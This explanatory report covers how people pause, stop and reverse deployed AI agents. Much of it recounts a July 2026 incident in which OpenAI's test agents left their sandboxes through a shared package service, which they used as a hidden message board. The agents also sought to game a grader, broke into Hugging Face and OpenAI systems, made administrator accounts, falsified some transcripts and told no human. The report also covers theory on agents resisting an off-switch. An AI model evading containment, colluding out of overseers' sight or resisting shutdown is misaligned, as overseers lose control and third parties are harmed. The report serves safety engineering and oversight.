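# Keeping human intervention possible in deployed AI agents

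## What it means to be able to intervene in a running agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it use tools to read files, change database entries, send messages, place orders and otherwise act on other systems. It chooses its own next step instead of following a fixed script. Businesses leave such agents to work for hours without a person watching each action, so somebody has to step in when an action turns out to be wrong. *Intervention capacity* is the ability of authorised people to pause, redirect, stop or reverse an agent's activity in time to matter. It depends partly on the model but mostly on the ordinary software around it, including the program that runs the model and the access keys that program holds.

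### One step of an agent at work

Suppose a retailer has an agent clean up its customer records overnight. The agent looks for entries that describe the same person, merges them, deletes the leftover entry and emails the customer to confirm the new details. It has a tool for each of these steps and can also write and run short scripts, for instance to compare addresses. Around 1 a.m., the model classifies record 4417 as a duplicate of record 2093.

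Engineers call the program that runs the model the *harness*. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes it as the layer between what a model outputs and what happens outside, and breaks its work into a repeating cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions and the history so far, sends it to the model, and sorts the reply into plain text and tool calls. It checks each call against its permission rules, carries out the calls that pass, and adds the results to the history before going round again. (The word is not settled. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails a model works under.)

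In the retailer's case, the reply contains a request to delete record 4417, but nothing has happened to the record yet. Perez (2026) emphasizes in *The Law of Stop* that a model only produces requests, and that a request becomes an action only when the program that holds the relevant account carries it out. The harness checks that its rules allow deletions, then sends the request to the database with a *credential*, a digital key that proves the caller may make changes. Any script the model wrote runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code can reach, and network rules determine where the sandbox's outgoing traffic, or *egress*, may go. The database deletes the record and confirms. The harness logs all this, and a *monitor*, often another AI model, checks the log for signs of trouble. The deletion is now a *side effect*, a change outside the agent's own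 run that remains after the run ends.

Real deployments often split these parts across several machines. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the harness, the sandbox and the log are separate, and the keys to outside services are kept in a vault. A proxy fetches a key when a tool call needs one, so the harness never handles it. Anthropic separated the parts so that each could fail without taking the others down. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, and if the model retries, a new sandbox can start. If the harness crashes, a new copy can read the log and resume from the last recorded event. This makes the service more reliable, but it also makes the agent harder to stop. If an engineer kills one process to stop the agent, the result looks just like a crash, and the system is designed to recover from crashes.

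### Grades of intervention

Suppose that during the clean-up the agent starts treating people who share a phone number as one person, and is now merging the records of husbands with those of their wives, and parents' records with their children's. The engineer on call has several options, which differ in how much they leave running.

The mildest intervention is to throttle the agent, for example to ten database changes a minute. The agent keeps working and may repeat its mistake, but it does less damage each minute while somebody works out what is happening. A pause stops the harness from sending new tool calls and leaves the run's history, keys and network connections in place. It does not cancel calls already sent. An engineer can also redirect the agent by changing its instructions during the run, for example to "merge only where the email address matches too". This depends on the model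 following the new instruction, unless the engineer also changes what the merge tool will accept.

Isolation cuts the agent off from other systems without ending it. The engineer revokes its keys or closes its network routes, and the harness keeps issuing calls, which now fail. The run stays available for inspection, which is often useful. Termination ends the process but doesn't stop work it has already handed off, such as emails waiting in the mail server's queue, a script scheduled for four in the morning, or a second agent that is checking addresses.

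Reversal repairs side effects rather than stopping anything. Here that means restoring deleted records and separating merged families, which makes little sense while the agent is still merging. Reversal is limited by the *commit point*, after which the tool that started a side effect can no longer undo it. If the database keeps deleted entries for thirty days, the retailer has thirty days to restore them. An email passes its commit point when the mail server sends it on.

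A stronger measure isn't always safer. To merge two records, the agent copies the order history from 4417 to 2093, then deletes 4417. If the engineer terminates the run between these operations and somebody restarts it, the agent may copy the history again, listing every order twice. Liu warns that an interruption mid-step followed by a retry can corrupt data without anyone noticing. The usual remedy is to build tools that can repeat an action without repeating its effect.

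Work that an agent delegates needs to be tracked separately. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that overseers should be able to stop a single action as well as a whole run, and that the system must reliably track every sub-process an agent has started or passed to other agents. They also want a safe way to resume, since some interruptions will turn out to be false alarms. Their proposals concern future markets of interacting agents, but the retailer faces the same problem on a small scale as soon as its agent asks a second one for help.

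### Six places to halt, and why one is rarely enough

The grades describe how forcefully to intervene, which is a separate question from where to intervene. Perez, a law professor, lists six places where people can halt a running agent and notes who usually controls each one.

| Site of the halt | What it stops for the retailer | What can carry on | Usual controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output, so no new requests | Deletions already requested | Model provider |
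| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent's calls to that tool | The program, which may retry or use another tool | Deployer (the retailer) |
| The server running the program | The loop on that machine | A new copy of the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | Answers to the harness | The program, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The hardware under the model | Computation on those processors | Programs and services on other machines | Chip maker or regulator |
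| The power supply | The equipment it feeds | Effects on other systems; logs may be damaged | Utility or data centre |

The engineer spends half an hour trying to stop the agent. At ten past two she revokes its database key, and the merging stops. The emails continue because the mail tool uses a different key, and customers now receive confirmations that contain a relative's details. She shuts down the server that runs the harness, but the hosting platform registers a failed job and starts a new copy on another machine, which reads the log and resumes the work. She phones the model provider, which suspends the retailer's account. That stops new requests, but the harness had already passed a batch of emails to the mail server, and they keep going out.

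Each of those measures worked at its own site. To stop all the activity, she needed to revoke both keys, switch off the automatic restart and clear the mail queue. She also needed to know beforehand that all of these existed, and to have the authority to act on them. According to Perez, a deployer typically controls the tool interfaces and perhaps the program's server, while the other sites belong to other firms. Intervening at any of the six sites cannot affect records already merged or emails already read.

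Perez does not present the list as complete. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 revealed another place to intervene, the shared channel through which a group of agents communicated. When many agents are deployed together, cutting off their shared channel could matter as much as stopping any one of them.

People who call stopping an AI system easy and people who call it nearly impossible are often talking about different cases. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who considers a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but thinks doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible. Vermeer adds that defenders can isolate or contain a system only if they know where it is running, and the retailer's engineer did not know about the second machine. In the same article, Eran Kahana of Stanford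 Law School prefers the term "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. That fits what happened to her that night better than the idea of a single switch, which still shapes much of the law on the subject.

### A property of the system and a preference of the agent

An international meeting of AI safety scientists in Singapore in May 2026 led to a definition of *interruptibility* that covers all of this. A system is interruptible if its operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions at any point, and if the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. "At any point" includes the moment between copying an order history and deleting the old record. Because operators must be able to reverse actions, the definition also covers repair.

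The tampering condition concerns what the agent can access, not how it behaves. Suppose that, to save time, somebody gave the clean-up agent an administrator's key that also opens the job scheduler, where the engineer's stop control is. The retailer's system would then fail the definition even if the agent never touched the scheduler. Giving the agent a key that doesn't open the scheduler would fix this without changing the model.

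When the engineer types "stop merging" into the agent's conversation, she makes a *stop request*, which the model reads and may or may not follow. Experiments on how often models comply have had mixed results. When she revokes the key, she makes an *external stop*, which works whether or not the model cooperates. As Perez points out, output in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until the program executes it, and the program is conventional software that conventional measures can halt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction. Training, prompts and classifiers influence what an agent tends to do, while the environment limits what it can do. If a key never enters the sandbox, code in the sandbox can't leak it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected route to its goal.

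A separate body of theory asks how to build an agent that accepts correction, a quality researchers call corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) considers an agent that learns from rewards, which people sometimes cut short by pressing a red button. The agent may learn to disable the button. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) reports their main result, which is that some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already avoid this problem, and others, such as Sarsa, need only an easy modification. (Q-learning rates an action by the best available continuation rather than by what actually followed, so interruptions don't distort the rating.) *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), considers a robot that is designed to serve a human's preferences but is unsure of the value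 U of some action to that human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so letting the human decide has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the better of the other two options, and it is strictly more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, which gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

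The robot's reason to defer weakens as it grows more confident or the human grows less reliable. Suppose an action would either help or harm by the same amount. The robot believes with probability p, above one half, that it would help, and the human judges wrongly with probability e. Waiting then beats acting only if e is smaller than 1 − p, meaning the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 60% sure will defer to somebody who is wrong a third of the time. One that is 95% sure will bypass anybody who is wrong more than one time in twenty, which may well include an engineer woken at two in the morning. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) highlights the same weakness. Elliott Thornley's theorems on shutdown, which Perez summarises, add that qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with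 the shutdown button.

That makes agent preferences a poor foundation for an engineering guarantee. The proofs hold for agents with explicit beliefs and values, and nobody can inspect a deployed language model to confirm that it meets their conditions. A stop also matters most when the agent has misjudged something, and an agent that has misjudged its task may misjudge the instruction to stop as well. Even an agent that is willing to stop cannot recall an email it has already sent. By contrast, the retailer can test a claim such as "after revocation, the database accepts no further change from this agent" by revoking the agent's key during a quiet period and then trying to make a change with it.

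A cooperative disposition still adds a good deal. External controls respond to signals that someone anticipated, and nobody at the retailer had set an alert for merged families. An agent that stopped at the first shared phone number and asked about it would have prevented the incident. Anthropic trains for this by putting Claude, its model, in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause. It reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in roughly twice as often. A cooperative agent can also finish the merge it is halfway through and list what remains undone. If the engineer revokes the agent's key instead, they have to reconstruct that list from the log. Some deployments also lack firm outer limits, for instance when an agent works on a person's own computer with that person's files and accounts. Anthropic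 acknowledges that model-level defences have to compensate in these cases.

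## The OpenAI incident of July 2026, seen as a failure to stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents rarely stopped themselves, and the limits around them failed one after another. People at OpenAI had several chances to halt the agents, but once they decided they didn't need to, and at other times they didn't know there was anything to halt. Almost all the dates and times here come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which uses UTC.

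The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. Each worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no sanctioned way to contact the others. But all the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply agents with software packages. Artifactory had an internet connection so that it could download those packages, and many agents logged into it with the same credential.

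### May and June: what staff saw

The trouble began in training on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and they gradually came to use Artifactory as a message board. Their shared credential already let each agent write where the others could read, so they didn't have to break anything to do this. By 26 May some had also found a flaw that let them make Artifactory connect to the internet for them.

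At about the same time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did with this information. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were talking to each other.

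Executives may have had a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* report from 29 September. Two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed.

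On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to scanning activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to be stopped.

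They had correctly identified the run and what it was doing, and they could have ended it. They seem not to have known about the administrator access, which responders discovered only on 5 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains no reasoning from employees, an omission that matters most for the advice of 27 June. One possible reason for that advice, though this is a guess, is that ExploitGym exists to make agents attack software, so scanning a network may have looked like part of the agent's task. OpenAI has been inconsistent about how badly it missed the early signs. It wrote in the technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in the summary post it published the same day.

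Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by itself, because agents from later runs carried it out. But it would have cut short the eight days in which the earlier agents controlled Artifactory. It might also have led somebody to ask, before the next runs began, why supposedly isolated agents were leaving each other messages.

### A shutdown that worked, and a restart two days later

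Late on 4 July, Artifactory collapsed under the agents' traffic. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The stop worked as intended, cutting off the agents' message board and their route to the internet at the same time, regardless of their preferences.

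Engineers had a rebuilt Artifactory running by 01:16 on 6 July. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaws they knew about and reported the main one to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. The rebuild also unintentionally erased the message board.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Whoever approved the restart could see that agents had taken over an internal service. By OpenAI's account, the company had not yet understood what the board and the internet access meant for keeping agents contained, so its repairs closed particular holes in Artifactory. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has since updated, OpenAI writes that it first understood even the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue, and its response in early July fits that pattern.

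After the rebuild, Artifactory still linked the sandboxes to the internet, and the research model behind most of the later activity still had the habits it had picked up in training. Part of that training had taken place while the board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for working around their limits. Deleting the messages did not remove those habits. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, an agent used it to reach the outside internet.

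The restart was arguably a worse mistake than the advice of 27 June. On 27 June, on-call staff had to judge an alert quickly while a test was running. By 7 July the tests had already stopped, so OpenAI would have lost little but time by waiting.

### 8 to 13 July: the attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied this period for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a new message board in the rebuilt service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI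 sells.

Many agents had tasks that could not be done. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed a grader would check how they had got the answers. They looked for clues about that grader, and some thought Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed.

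On 10 July they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early on 11 July they extracted confidential data from one of the company's production servers, and at 16:07 that day they began running their own commands there. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI was the only party that could have ended the runs, and nobody there noticed. The company already used AI monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company had by then used hindsight to improve its monitors on this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar incident. A page is also only a warning, and staff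 who received a warning on 27 June let the run continue.

The agents didn't raise the alarm either. Wijk and colleagues searched their reasoning and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. Yet the agents developed their own rules for stopping each other, without human involvement. They posted messages marked HOLD or VETO before risky steps, and sometimes obeyed them. One agent dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another vetoed it as social engineering.

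At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at once. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the agents, since none of them had discussed running out of budget at that time, but they could not establish why. OpenAI's event table has no entry for the stoppage, and the company dates its response to a week later, so the stoppage was probably not an attempt to end the attack.

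This accidental halt slowed the attack considerably but did not end it. Killing individual agents, even important ones, did not remove the credentials and tools they had already shared, so the remaining agents could still use them. Over the following day, those agents collected more credentials and copied private source code.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by locking the agents out of its systems. It also got Modal, a cloud computing company, to lock them out of a customer's sandbox that they had been using as a base. This external stop required no knowledge of whose agents they were. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one concluded that the service must be overloaded and waited for it to recover. But Hugging Face could not stop the agents themselves, which were still running on OpenAI's machines and turned back to OpenAI's internal network.

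The public learned of the intrusion on 16 July from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had caught it with AI-assisted detection and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but for three days after the disclosure it did not recognise them as its own, even though it had read a description of what they did.

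### From the alert of 19 July to the last checkpoint

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, the agents did some of their most serious damage inside OpenAI. By 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that these included sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. At 15:59 the agents took full control of a machine underneath their test environment, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account.

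Agents running on a different internal model were also active that day, in a separate test. They found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Ending the earlier agents' runs would not have removed that material, just as shutting down the retailer's agent would not have emptied its mail queue.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six workloads that the agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. They stopped ExploitGym from launching and initially blocked all outgoing network access from the sandboxes. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials, and the two companies realised they might be investigating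 the same incident.

OpenAI then widened the shutdown in stages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload involving the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a model to get outputs) related to the research model and models derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop after the 23 July report. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

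| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May | Alert that staff traced to the board, 27 June | 46 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Staff take Artifactory offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Rebuilt Artifactory comes online, 6 July, 01:16 | An agent reaches the internet through it, 8 July, 00:06 | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Agents first run commands on a Hugging Face server, 11 July, 16:07 | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 7 days 20 hours |
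| Alert of 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known checkpoint, 29 July | 10 days |

The intervals measure different kinds of delay, and the longest delays came before anyone tried to stop anything. In the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems while staff investigated. The ten days that followed were probably no worse, since OpenAI's event table lists no further actions by the agents after responders began stopping runs. But those ten days show that OpenAI lacked a complete list of where the model family was running, so Vermeer's warning about systems that defenders cannot locate also applied to a developer and its own models.

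(The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, and so did most of the attack. OpenAI does not say whether this slowed its staff. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.)

### The controls that failed

The shared credential made the first message board possible, but it also made individual agents harder to stop. When many agents use the same key, an engineer cannot revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others, and cannot tell from the key alone which agent did what.

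On 9 July OpenAI's outbound controls correctly blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got through using Artifactory, which was allowed to connect. OpenAI had restricted what each sandbox could reach directly, but a sandbox could still send requests through a service with wider access.

Information about the incident also stayed scattered. One team saw the message board in May, and on-call responders identified it again on 27 June. But the leaders in charge eight days later did not know the board existed, and they repaired a broken service without knowing how the agents had been using it. Hugging Face's disclosure then gave OpenAI another description of the same agents. OpenAI now names weak escalation of early warnings as one of the causes.

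Responders seem to have had no quick way to halt everything. They started with individual runs, then moved on to the whole evaluation, the model family, its derivatives and a stray checkpoint. OpenAI has since begun building tools that can halt workloads across the company by type, agent or task. It is also redesigning its research network and has adopted a rule that staff should pause any activity that triggers an alert of the highest severity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

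OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the safeguards it uses for customers. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the production system prompt (the standing instructions that customers' agents receive) and the review step in which a second model checks risky tool calls. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily models attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the production harness and system prompt could cut this tendency to less than 1% of its earlier level. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

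These results are a good reason not to expect customers' agents to behave like the ones in July, but they are less reassuring about whether staff could stop agents that did. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers still leaves seven, and a single agent started the main message board. The safeguards make an attack less likely to begin, or they block particular actions within it. They don't give staff a list of every running copy of a model, or connect an observation in May with an alert in June. A business with shared keys and well-connected internal services could have the same problems with ordinary commercial agents.

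### What the outside investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them computing credits, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside researchers in influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

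After their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which turned out to hold only around 30% of the relevant activity. By the end they had about 1,300, which they estimate covered slightly over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of these transcripts. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access after the incident.

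The investigation's narrow scope limits what it shows about why the agents were not stopped. The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The agreement left out how well safeguards had worked, how OpenAI investigated the incident, what it planned to change, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more alarming than the findings. The investigators reconstructed what the agents did and thought in unusual detail, but they did not assess the advice of 27 June, the approval to restart on 7 July or the stops that began on 19 July. The detailed account of those decisions is still OpenAI's own.

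## How to measure the ability to intervene

OpenAI could reconstruct its delays only after its agents had done harm. A business can collect similar figures beforehand by stopping its own agents on purpose and recording what happens. Five quantities cover most of what it needs to know:

- *Stop delay* is the time from the start of harmful activity to its last side effect.
- *Late effects* are side effects that land after somebody has ordered the stop, or even after the system has confirmed it.
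- *Coverage* is the share of running agents, sub-agents and credentials that the stop reaches.
- *Reversibility* is the share of side effects that people can repair afterwards.
- *Failure on demand* is the event that the stop does not work when somebody uses it.

### From delay to damage

Stop delay has three parts. Detection (D) runs from the first harmful action to an alert, decision (C) from the alert to the order to stop, and execution (E) from the order until the controls take hold. Suppose side effects land at a steady rate r, and q more have left the agent but not yet landed when the controls take hold. The total number of side effects is then

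N = r(D + C + E) + q

Suppose the retailer's clean-up agent starts merging families again on another night. Each minute, two wrong merges go through and two emails about them go out, for a total of four side effects. An alert fires after 5 minutes. The engineer needs 30 minutes to wake up, read the log and decide, then 1 minute to revoke both keys. Ten more emails are still waiting in the mail server at that point. The total is 4 × (5 + 30 + 1) + 10 = 154 side effects.

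If the harness instead pauses the agent as soon as the alert fires, C falls to zero and the total is 4 × (5 + 0 + 1) + 10 = 34. The wait for a human decision caused 120 of the original 154 effects. Making execution instantaneous would have prevented four of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats a claim by the chip maker NVIDIA that its hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. That would hardly help the retailer, whose agent merges the wrong families without crossing any boundary. Once the pause is automatic, clearing the mail queue prevents as many effects as detecting the problem two and a half minutes sooner.

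Stopping agents without waiting for a human decision leads to some wrong stops. *OpenSec* (2026) put four AI models in the role of security staff responding to an attack. One of them, GPT-5.2, took some containment action in all 40 of its test episodes, and in 82.5% of them at least one of those actions hit the wrong target. The models could identify the real threat, but they acted too readily. A drill should therefore also count how much legitimate work a stop interrupts. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) scores both whether a stop works and whether it spares legitimate work, since a stop that halted every agent would otherwise get a perfect score. The retailer can tolerate false alarms more easily if the automatic measure is a pause, which the engineer can lift in the morning.

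The formula assumes that all side effects matter equally and that the rate is constant, and neither assumption is safe. A wrong merge that nobody notices for a month matters more than a duplicate email, so it makes sense to keep a separate total for each kind of effect. The rate can also rise when groups of agents share what they find, as it did with the agents in July.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives a similar formula that covers only the time after an authority revokes a key: the number of unauthorised operations is the agent's speed multiplied by the time the key keeps working. In simulations of an agent making 100 calls per unit of time, a key that expired after 60 units allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls, a revocation notice sent immediately but received 5 units later allowed 500, and a key limited to 50 uses allowed 50. When the uses run out, the agent has to ask for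 a new key and the authority refuses, so a faster agent reaches the limit sooner but makes no more unauthorised calls. But if the authority renews keys automatically until someone notices a problem, the limit would not prevent any of the 140 effects that happen in the retailer's case before the engineer decides.

Some researchers have timed parts of the delay with working agents. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), agents checked after relevant steps whether they had just caused an incident, and repaired it if so. The checks took about 7 seconds for agents writing code and 12 for agents operating a web browser, and the repairs took about 11 and 26 seconds. These figures are encouraging, but the agents did their own checking and repairs, and the developers had written rules for the kinds of incident in the test, whereas the retailer had no rule about families. In *Optional Traps* (2026),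 a gateway served a decoy key to three agents and revoked each one's access when it used the key, 39, 54 and 59 seconds later. The gateway then refused their next 58 requests. Nearly all of the time before revocation passed before the agents used the key. A legitimate agent that already had the correct key also used the decoy and lost its access.

A test of the ability to intervene should time how long the agent takes to stop, which can be much longer than the system takes to refuse a command. The safety checks that can refuse a command in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) add a median of 0.12 milliseconds, but an emergency stop requested through the model needs at least one full model turn, and cutting the motors needs two. The project therefore relied on a human pilot with a radio switch that acts directly on the autopilot.

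### What a confirmed stop leaves running

A status message such as "key revoked" can mean that the issuer has recorded the revocation, that another server has received it, or that every gateway that checks the key now refuses it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) separates these stages in a test on 16 cloud servers. Two receiving servers each passed revocations on to four gateways, which controlled access to a file service and a database. With the connections working, no test call changed a file or a database row. When the researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still stored the revocation and reported success, but its four gateways let through 112 of 225 test calls, all of which changed a file or a database row.

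The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again on a second set of servers. The share of roughly half reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers, not how often revocation fails in practice. But the result does show that a receiver can return a success message when half the gateways aren't enforcing the revocation at all. The success message and the receiver's stored copy of the revocation look the same whether or not the gateways enforce it, so somebody has to check for confirmations from the gateways and for side effects.

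Liu and colleagues also tested this with a live agent that could choose its next step after each reply. In 20 runs with working revocation, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways denied them all. In 20 runs with the broken connection, it made 344 further calls, which caused 145 side effects. The agent rarely completed its assigned tasks, so these counts are weak evidence about a competent agent's workload. The results suggest that refusing calls can make an agent give up, and that incomplete revocation lets it carry on as before.

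Other familiar signs that a stop has succeeded are just as incomplete, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains. After a service acknowledges a cancellation, work it delegated may still finish. Revoking a key may not affect other keys derived from it, or operations that a service has already accepted. In the paper's small suite of scripted tests, an already scheduled effect still occurred after cancellation alone, but not when the receiving service had also been told to refuse it. The paper classifies a stop as complete, incomplete or indeterminate. If a service does not answer, the stop is indeterminate, however long the operator has waited.

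Coverage measures this as a percentage, but a high percentage can still hide a serious gap. Suppose ten agents share the retailer's work equally and a stop reaches nine of them. The tenth still causes 0.4 side effects a minute. If nobody notices it for eight hours, it adds 192 side effects, more than the original incident caused. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes "zombie agents" that keep working for minutes to hours after an operator shuts them down, because the systems that check their keys have not been notified.

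The harder part of measuring coverage is counting all the agents that are running. A company that stops every agent on its list will measure 100% coverage even if the list is incomplete. OpenAI's staff believed they had shut down every workload in a model family, but found another checkpoint six days later. A credible count needs a second source, such as the model provider's billing records or the database's log of which keys made changes.

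### How much people can undo

Of the 154 side effects in the retailer's incident, 72 are wrong merges, which the engineer can probably reverse if the deleted records still exist. The other 82 are emails, which can't be unsent. Stopping the agent too late therefore has very different consequences for the merges and the emails.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools available to agents into five classes, from tools that change nothing to tools whose effects nobody can undo. An action counts as exactly restorable only if the earlier state was saved in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Of the 203 tools that change something, Waghmare and Sufi placed 115, or 57%, in the irreversible class.

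That figure is provisional. When one of the two authors reviewed 150 of the labels with AI assistance, he gave 67 tools a more severe class than the draft did and six a milder one. Much of the disagreement was about definitions, such as whether an incidental notification to an outsider makes a change irreversible. The figure also counts tools, not how often agents use them, so a business would do better to count its own agent's actions over an ordinary week. *Revisable by Design* (2026) moves closer to this by defining a "reversibility ratio" for a whole task.

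Checking for a backup is a poor test of reversibility. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its original contents but erased changes that somebody else had made in the meantime. Similarly, if a customer updates an address in the morning, restoring last night's database to undo an agent's mistake will also undo the customer's update.

### Failure on demand

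A stop mechanism that takes one minute is useless if it fails when it is needed. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller et al., 2026) compares AI shutdown mechanisms with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants under hazardous conditions. Engineers of those systems have long had to estimate how likely a rarely used stop is to fail, and their methods partly apply to AI agents.

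The dangerous faults are silent, meaning that nobody notices them until somebody tries to stop the agent. For example, a developer might give the clean-up agent a new key for the mail tool, and nobody adds it to the script that revokes all the agent's keys. If silent faults occur at an average rate of λ a year, and somebody tests the stop every T years and repairs what is broken, the chance of a fault between two tests is about λT, provided λT is small. A fault is equally likely to occur at any point between tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half that period. The average probability that the stop fails when needed is therefore about λT/2.

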